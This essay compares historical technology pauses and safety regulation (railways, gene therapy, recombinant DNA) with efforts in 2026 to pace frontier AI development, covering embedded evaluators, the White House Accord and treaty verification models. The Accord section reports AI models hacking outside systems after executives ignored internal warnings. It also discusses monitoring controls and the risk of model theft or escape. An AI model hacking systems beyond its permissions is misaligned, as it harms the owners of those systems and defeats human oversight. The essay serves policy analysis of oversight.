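The government had railway inspectors from 1840, but for decades they had little power. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* (Irish Statute Book) allowed them to investigate accidents but not to interfere in a company's affairs.

Official figures also missed most railway deaths. The statistician William Farr counted 797 in 1868 from death certificates, while the official return, compiled from company reports, listed 150 (Royal Statistical Society, 2013). Yet passengers were fairly safe. Farr put the chance of dying on a journey at less than one in eight million and thought the risk had fallen fivefold since the 1840s. He credited lawsuits, because companies feared having to compensate the families of rich passengers, who travelled on the same trains as everyone else.

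Railway workers had much less protection than passengers. In 1874, 788 workers died, according to ORR's *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015), compared with about 35 passengers a year in Farr's figures. Workers then usually couldn't sue an employer over a colleague's mistake. Liability made railways safer mainly for people whose families could go to court, so lawsuits may likewise make AI safer for customers without making it safe for the public.

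In 1889 a crash at Armagh in Ireland killed 80 people, and the ORR traces compulsory automatic brakes to the inquiry that followed. The law quoted in Festipedia's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1889* also let the government require signalling that kept trains apart. Engineers had developed both technologies years earlier. A pause in the 1840s would have brought them into use sooner only if Parliament had also let inspectors require them.

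### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Arizona with a rare liver disorder, which he controlled with pills and a special diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors used a modified cold virus to carry a working gene into the liver. The trial was testing safety, and nobody expected it to improve his health. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days after receiving the virus. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* calls this the first death directly attributed to gene transfer, a field in which more than 4,000 patients had taken part by early 2000.

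Journalists and officials soon found serious lapses, which Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019) describes:

- Two earlier patients had suffered serious side effects, but the researchers neither told regulators immediately nor halted the trial, as the rules required.
- The researchers had promised stricter limits on who could take part and never introduced them.
- Gelsinger's liver was working poorly before the injection, so he arguably should not have received it.
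- Nobody told him about the earlier side effects, or that high doses of similar viruses had killed two monkeys.

James Wilson, who ran the institute, also had a financial interest in the trial. He and his family owned 30% of a company with rights to his discoveries, and he received shares worth about $13.5 million when another firm bought the company in 2000. Wilson denied that money had influenced the study.

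The problem went beyond one university. Regulators found that 691 volunteers in gene therapy trials had fallen ill or died in the previous seven years, and that researchers had reported only 39 of these cases promptly. A government review had warned in 1995 that significant problems remained in every basic aspect of the field.

Stopping after the earlier side effects would have delayed the researchers only a little. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab* reports that the institute admitted some lapses but maintained that they had not caused Gelsinger's death. Wilson later concluded that a previous infection had probably primed Gelsinger's immune system. A delay alone would not have revealed this, but Gelsinger might have withdrawn if the researchers had told him what they knew. Ten years later, Wilson warned other scientists against repeating gene therapy's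 "hyperaccelerated transition to the clinic".

#### The lost years

The biochemist Jennifer Doudna, who helped develop the gene-editing tool CRISPR, told Distillations that Gelsinger's death made most of the field disappear for at least a decade. The field had another setback between 2002 and 2004, when five of the 20 children in a European trial developed leukaemia after treatment. In Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures*, the researcher Guangping Gao says the field then entered a "five-to-10-year dark age". According to Scientific American's *Tribulations of a Trial*, Wilson thinks a fall was inevitable and that Gelsinger's death merely triggered it.

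Researchers also put some of those years to good use. Wilson switched to a family of viruses that provoke much weaker immune reactions, starting with safe ones and trying to make them more effective. In 2019 American regulators approved a treatment that uses one of these viruses against a fatal muscle disease. Perhaps the field would have reached that point sooner if its leaders had worked on safer viruses before they rushed into trials, but nobody can say by how much.

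### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off only two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would add DNA from animal viruses to bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, although nobody could have forced them.

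About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They still ruled out a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued detailed rules in June 1976.

The pause therefore lasted seven months if it ended with the meeting, or almost two years if it ended with the official rules. Some experiments had to wait for the agency to relax those rules, which it did from 1979 onwards.

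#### Whether it was needed

James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but soon regretted it and campaigned against the rules. He thought the scientists had frightened the public about dangers they had no evidence for. Berg continued to defend the pause. In *Nature* in 2008, he noted that researchers had since done countless experiments without any known harm to public health. But he argued that nobody could have been sure of this in 1974, and that the open debate had earned the public's trust.

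The good safety record doesn't settle the argument, because the precautions may have contributed to it. But the record stayed good after regulators dropped most of them, so the original danger was probably small. Watson was closer to right about the risk, but Berg had the better judgment of what was reasonable to do before anyone knew how large it was.

Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the scientists defined the problem too narrowly, as laboratory accidents, and left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. She also thinks governments relaxed the rules because of commercial and scientific competition as well as new evidence.

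The rules did slow some researchers down. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to travel to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, because the American rules required maximum containment for their experiment, and the experiment failed. Genentech, a small Californian company, built its insulin genes from chemicals, which the rules did not cover, and announced success that September, beating the Harvard team. Diabetics lost little from the Harvard team's failure because Genentech had succeeded.

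### How historians treat hype

Enthusiasm helped fund the railways and hurry gene therapy into trials. Historians of technology disagree about whether such enthusiasm is mostly a distraction or a necessary part of progress.

David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that historians pay too much attention to inventions and too little to the things people use. Old technologies last much longer than promoters expect, and a new one matters only as far as it improves on the best alternative. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel made that comparison for American railways. He estimated that if the country had relied on canals and wagons instead, its income in 1890 would have been less than 5% lower.

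This view makes delay look less harmful, because people would keep using and improving what they already have. It applies well to many uses of AI, such as writing office documents. It is less reassuring to someone with an incurable disease, who has no good alternative in the meantime.

Carlota Perez sees more value in booms. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she divides each technological revolution into two periods. In the installation period, investors pour money into new infrastructure until a crash. In the deployment period, governments and businesses adapt, and the benefits spread more widely. The railway mania is one of her main examples. In a 2024 essay, *What Is AI's Place in History?*, she treats AI as part of the computer revolution that began in the 1970s rather than as a new revolution.

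Perez's pattern suggests that society usually makes rules for a technology after the crash. That was tolerable for railways, where the crash destroyed savings but left the tracks in place. Waiting for a crash would be a poor plan for a technology whose first major failure could be irreversible. The pattern is also loose enough to fit many histories, so it can't be used to predict whether or when an AI crash will come.

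#### Critics who believe the brochure

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, thinks critics often make hype worse. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's claims about what a technology can do but presents the promised benefits as dangers. Such critics make the product sound powerful and draw attention away from its more ordinary harms.

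Odlyzko recounts that opponents of the early railways warned that trains would make horses scarce and ruin the cavalry. Promoters also expected fewer horses but welcomed the change, because the land that fed horses could feed people instead. Both sides were wrong, since the railways increased the demand for horses to carry people and goods to and from stations.

Odlyzko also suspects that the sceptics of the 1840s encouraged investment by warning about the wrong danger. They concentrated on whether the country could afford to build so many lines and hardly asked whether enough passengers would use them. But in *The Role of the Media in a Bubble*, Campbell, Turner and Walker find no evidence that the tone of press coverage worsened or ended the mania, so critics may have less influence than Vinsel fears.

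His criticism fits some warnings about AI, particularly those from companies selling shares. But a claim can be true even if it also works as advertising. AI has also reached many of its promoters' targets, though sometimes late, so critics who assume a promised ability will never arrive risk being unprepared if it does.

### The missing cases

People remember disasters caused by haste because the victims can be identified. Those who die waiting for a treatment usually don't know that it would have saved them if it had come sooner. In the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that Americans had died because beta blockers, a type of heart drug, reached the US years later than Britain. Far more people have heard of thalidomide, which American regulators kept off the market, than of this delay.

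Suppose 100 companies rush a product and 100 others wait a year. Five of the rushed products cause a scandal, 95 do some good a year early, and none of the delayed ones causes a scandal. A historian who studies only the scandals will find that every one involved a rushed product. The historian can't tell from this whether rushing was worth the risk, because that depends on how much harm the five did and how much good the 95 did in the extra year.

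People also tend to forget successful booms, which makes it seem as if manias always end badly. Odlyzko notes that historians seldom mention the profitable railway mania of the 1830s, though it was about half the size of the famous one of the 1840s.

The bias can also run the other way, because when precautions work, nothing happens, and people may decide they were unnecessary. If the engineers had found the Comet's fault in February 1954, the Naples flight would only have been delayed, and some people would have complained about the expense. No historian will ever write about a technology that killed everyone, so the historical record contains only dangers that people survived, and we can't conclude from it that the next one will be survivable.

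### Historians on the AI boom

Much of the historical writing about AI in 2025 was about money. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), the business scholars Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch studied dozens of earlier technologies and found that bubbles tend to form when nobody knows how a technology will make money, investors can buy shares in companies that depend on it, many of those investors are inexperienced, and there is an exciting story about it. The journalist Brian Merchant applied their test to AI for *Wired* in October 2025, with Goldfarb's help, and found that it met all four conditions.

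A bubble would not prove that AGI is far away. The railway investors lost their money on a technology that did transform the country. A crash might slow the race by making chips harder to finance, but it could also tempt struggling companies to cut their safety budgets first.

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How Progress Ends* (2025) that decentralised societies are good at discovering new technologies because many people can try different ideas, while centralised ones are better at scaling up what already works. On this account, a government that put all its effort into one AGI project could move quickly in the wrong direction. Frey writes more about prosperity than safety, but his argument also weakens the case for a national crash programme.

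*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues from economic history that AI will spread over decades. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. If AI follows the same path, society will have time to correct mistakes as they appear. Rendall was more pessimistic in 2026, arguing from the case of nuclear weapons that a technology can become too useful to give up before people agree on how dangerous it is.

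The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Electric motors spread slowly through factories and did not help engineers design better motors, whereas AI helps to build AI inside companies that have already reorganised around it. The electricity comparison is therefore a good guide to when most businesses will change, but a poor one to how long AI companies have to make their systems safe.

### When leads lasted and when pauses were cheap

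First movers kept their advantage when rivals could not easily replace them. A railway that already had the best route between two cities was hard to compete with, and the Great Western, authorised by Parliament in 1835, was still paying an 8% dividend in 1845. Genentech licensed its insulin to Eli Lilly, which already had the factories and customers, and Lilly is still one of the world's largest insulin makers. De Havilland had no such protection, because airlines could buy better aircraft from other manufacturers.

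Today's AI companies look more like de Havilland, since their customers can switch to a rival's model within days. This weakens the commercial argument for rushing. But the historical comparison doesn't address the view that AGI would improve itself so fast that nobody could catch up, because no earlier product could improve itself.

The recombinant DNA pause disrupted little because few laboratories could do the experiments and no company was yet selling the results. The scientists also stopped only a small part of their work, and they had a date to meet and decide what to do next. Grounding the Comet was much more disruptive because BOAC had passengers to carry and a national industry to protect, so the pressure to resume was stronger. Berg warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it is too late to repeat Asilomar.

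Biologists have since tried to act early again. In December 2024, 38 scientists urged others not to create "mirror life", bacteria built from mirror-image versions of normal molecules, because immune systems might fail to recognise them. Nobody could make such bacteria yet, and no business depended on them, so researchers gave up little by agreeing. Nobody sells superintelligence yet either, but companies do sell the models that may lead to it, and they would lose some of that income if they stopped working towards it.

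## Attempts to slow down in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, some of the companies racing to build AGI tried to add a safety phase while continuing to compete. By early December, Anthropic had delayed a training run and six companies had promised to hire safety auditors, but the leading companies had not agreed on a limit to how fast they would develop AI.

Some staff at AI companies supported the idea before their leaders took it up. In a July letter that Fortune (2026) calls careful and slightly vague, employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

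### Amodei's September plan

On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access to its systems, similar to an employee's access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, partly because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

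Amodei starts with evaluators, although they don't slow anyone down by themselves, because a promise to go slowly is worth little if rivals can't tell whether the company is keeping it. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed the plan within hours, according to Parekh, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. Their support required little of them at that point, because only the first step involved a company acting alone, and Anthropic had volunteered for it. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees the access Amodei had described. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

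### What Anthropic slowed down

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei went further, announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security researchers could use it immediately. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

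The table includes the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require. The delays are Lifland's median estimates, and he considers those for this longer wait highly uncertain.

| Measure | What it holds back | Who could check it | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | One large training run | METR's staff at Anthropic | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic's use of a new model in capability research | METR's staff at Anthropic | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything |
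| Legal wait of 60–90 days | The same use at every leading American company | Embedded evaluators and a government agency | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |

The six-week delay slows progress by only two or three days because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better training methods in the meantime, and the January run will benefit from whatever they find. Lifland thinks his group's model slightly understates this slowdown.

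Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because a company that delays six weeks can lose much of its commercial lead while hardly changing when someone builds a dangerous system.

Besides delay, Anthropic wanted to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment before training a stronger one. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Parekh. These staff found and fixed over 18,000 security problems, using Anthropic's own models for much of the search. Some of those fixes might have prevented a serious theft or escape, a benefit that an estimate of delay doesn't include.

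The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14, a gap the article attributes to competition and pressure from investors. That is plausible, though there was no immediate sign that investors minded, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement.

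### A legal speed limit

A waiting period slows the loop in which AI helps to build better AI, because researchers have to work with an older model. Suppose AI's contribution to research doubles every five months. A company that can use only models at least 75 days old gets about 29% less help than it would from the newest model, while a 14-day wait reduces that help by 6%. If progress speeds up until AI's contribution doubles every month, the reductions rise to 82% and 27%. The same rule therefore slows a company more as the takeoff gets faster, which is when extra time matters most.

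In estimating the legal wait, Lifland generously assumes that from January 2027 the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none significant on its own. Regulators would need to count the total improvement since the last approved model, or companies would have an incentive to take small steps.

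Inspectors would find the wait harder to check than a delay in training, because a training run occupies a huge number of chips and is hard to hide from anyone inside the company. During the wait, a model is allowed to work on safety but not on capability, and a single project can advance both. An evaluator would have to read records of the model's work and decide which kind it was.

The waiting period is one of five rules Amodei wants Congress to pass for companies at or near the frontier. These companies would also have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally, submit to testing by the government or a licensed outside tester, and allow evaluators to be embedded in the company. The fifth rule would block the training or deployment of models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Together, the rules would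 close the main gap in the voluntary tests from earlier in the year, which a company could avoid by not releasing a model.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and is usually harder on the companies than Amodei is, agrees with him on both points.

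### The White House Accord

President Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined him in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
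2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives everyone's reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The fourth layer addresses the risk that executives will ignore internal safety warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that hears directly from auditors would make these warnings harder to ignore.

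The Accord sets no waiting period or capability limit and creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company can build all four layers and still develop AI as fast as it likes. The Accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as evidence that the companies were already taking responsibility.

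The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on those described in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that none of these deadlines requires an auditor to finish an audit.

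### Too weak, too slow or too dangerous

Many critics of the slowdown accept that AI is dangerous but don't trust the person proposing to manage it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed rules for it. The rules would make competitors adopt practices Anthropic already had, and Anthropic could revise its own promises when they became inconvenient.

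Karpf's best argument is that evaluators who work at Anthropic by invitation lack the power of bank supervisors, who are sent by a government that can impose heavy fines. He has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of the pay to apply for one eventually. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

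METR's record so far is better than that comparison suggests, because METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence on automated research. However, Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's November study, and a report of rapid progress might not hurt a company that is about to sell shares. Karpf's objection is also weaker against Amodei's November essay, because he now wants a government that can block a model and courts that can still punish negligence.

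Karpf also wrote that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public, and Anthropic listed its shares in November. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at the time, so it still needed investors despite the delay.

#### The case for going slower

Lifland welcomes Amodei's steps but thinks they fall far short. He supports the risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators, but would make the waiting period longer than 90 days. He is less keen on capability thresholds, because someone has to judge whether a model's safety has kept up, and the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes over that judgment. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because inspectors can count chips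 without deciding whether a model is safe.

Lifland expects alignment to take many years, so he would rather pause and negotiate with China than rely on waiting periods. The pause would also show China that the United States was serious. If China seems determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing and look for ways to slow China down.

Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make AI safe. He also thinks Anthropic's efforts to set a good example encourage others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. This does more harm than good if even the best safety practices are inadequate, as he believes.

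#### The objections from Washington and Beijing

Asked about Amodei's September plan, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the country has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways. He supports three bills in Congress on chips and related technology.

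That reply makes the third step of his plan harder, because Beijing already sees the plan as a Cold War tactic. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Governments often talk this way before negotiations, and the two countries did agree in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents, though it doesn't require either country to slow down.

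### Drafts of a treaty

Two detailed proposals describe what an agreement with China might contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until it can be developed safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded.

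The draft limits training runs by FLOP, the number of basic calculations a run uses. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller runs. The ban is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times the limit to train. People could keep using existing models.

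Verification depends on the fact that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The process would work roughly like this:

1. Governments find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity use and whistleblowers.
2. They track new chips from the few factories that can make them.
3. Owners move any group of more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, or the equivalent, into a monitored facility.
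4. Inspectors with physical access check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this work.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At realistic speeds, they would need two to five years to reach the banned amount of training, but only one to three weeks to reach the amount that requires approval. A small hidden group of chips could therefore break the lower limit easily, but not the upper one.

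Better algorithms would weaken both limits by letting developers do more with the same computation, so the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect. This ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce. A researcher may need only a computer, which is harder to find than a data centre's building and power supply, so inspectors would have to rely heavily on interviews and informants.

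Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and the system could help authoritarian governments. They also admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. But they think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, and that even a joint pause by the two countries would last only a couple of years unless they could restrain everyone else.

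The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in 2026, would let development continue for longer before a pause. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers may train models only in audited facilities and must make their research transparent.

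### How long restraint can last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a model of a leading country and a follower to ask when such an agreement would hold. The follower is six months behind but, as in Gan's earlier work, needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. It progresses partly by copying, and as the gap narrows there is less left to copy. If progress were otherwise steady and copying supplied u times as much of it as the follower's own research when the leader stopped, then

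$$\frac{\text{time to catch up}}{\text{original lag}}=\frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}.$$

When u is 4, catching up takes about twice the original lag. The full model's assumption of 12 months implies that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress by copying, but nobody has measured that share.

The leader can hold back for longer than 12 months if it doesn't stop completely. It stays ahead indefinitely if it devotes about 0.9% of its computing power to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it devotes 0.5% to capability research and a quarter to safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

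A joint pause can last longer without either country falling behind. The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe, assuming that both countries use the pause for safety research and that the first to finish the takeoff period can then end the danger from the other.

| Pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|
| None | 80% |
| Leader alone, 12 months | 29% |
| Both countries, 12 months | 27% |
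| Both countries, 24 months | 7% |
| Both countries, 36 months | 2.3% |
| Both countries, 48 months | 1.5% |

A joint pause is safer than pausing alone almost entirely because it lasts longer. For the first 12 months, it is hardly safer. The low risk estimates also depend heavily on whether the winner can protect everyone. If the follower carries on to the end with its weaker safety work, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79% instead of 7%.

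Gan's model also applies to Amodei's waiting period, a delay before the leader may use new models in research. In the model, if the follower keeps racing, this delay makes the leader's own AI safer but raises the risk for the world. The delay takes effect mostly late in the takeoff period and lets a less careful follower catch up when both have very powerful systems. A wait in one country might still be worthwhile if it helped bring the other into an agreement, but the model does not include that possibility.

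#### Why the agreement weakens with time

Each country in a joint pause might secretly go ahead. Gan gives each side illustrative payoffs of 2.5 if both cooperate, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if both race. A country that gets caught in time ends up in a race, so it has no reason to cheat if its chance of being caught is at least

$$\frac{3.2-2.5}{3.2-1}\approx32\%.$$

Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they are far from perfect. But a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping detection, which is a serious risk if one successful attempt could lead to disaster.

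Inspectors also have less time to catch a cheat as the pause goes on. Chips keep accumulating, so a country that breaks the agreement later can advance faster. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. To keep the chance of detection at 32%, both sides have to pay for more intensive monitoring. Once the time to catch up falls below 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them.

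| Conditions | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---:|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |

None of these is long enough for the 36-month pause that cuts the risk to 2.3%, let alone Plan A's five years. The countries could combine cheaper monitoring with shared safety work, or limit the growth in computing power that makes the time run out. Keeping the follower short of chips also helps, because a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement would be easy to enforce only if China accepted being behind, and Beijing has already objected to that.

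Month 18.9 is not a reliable date to plan a treaty around, because Gan made up the payoffs. The model also leaves out the danger that inspections reveal military or commercial secrets, so it understates the cost of monitoring. It treats even a temporary lead as decisive. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes first after it restarts. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

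The timing of an agreement may be the more urgent problem. Plan A begins in 2029, but the group behind it now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with American regulation may be better than waiting for a deal with China. Lotz reports growing calls in Washington for new restrictions. The next Congress meets in January 2027, the month Anthropic must decide whether to start its delayed training run or extend the delay.
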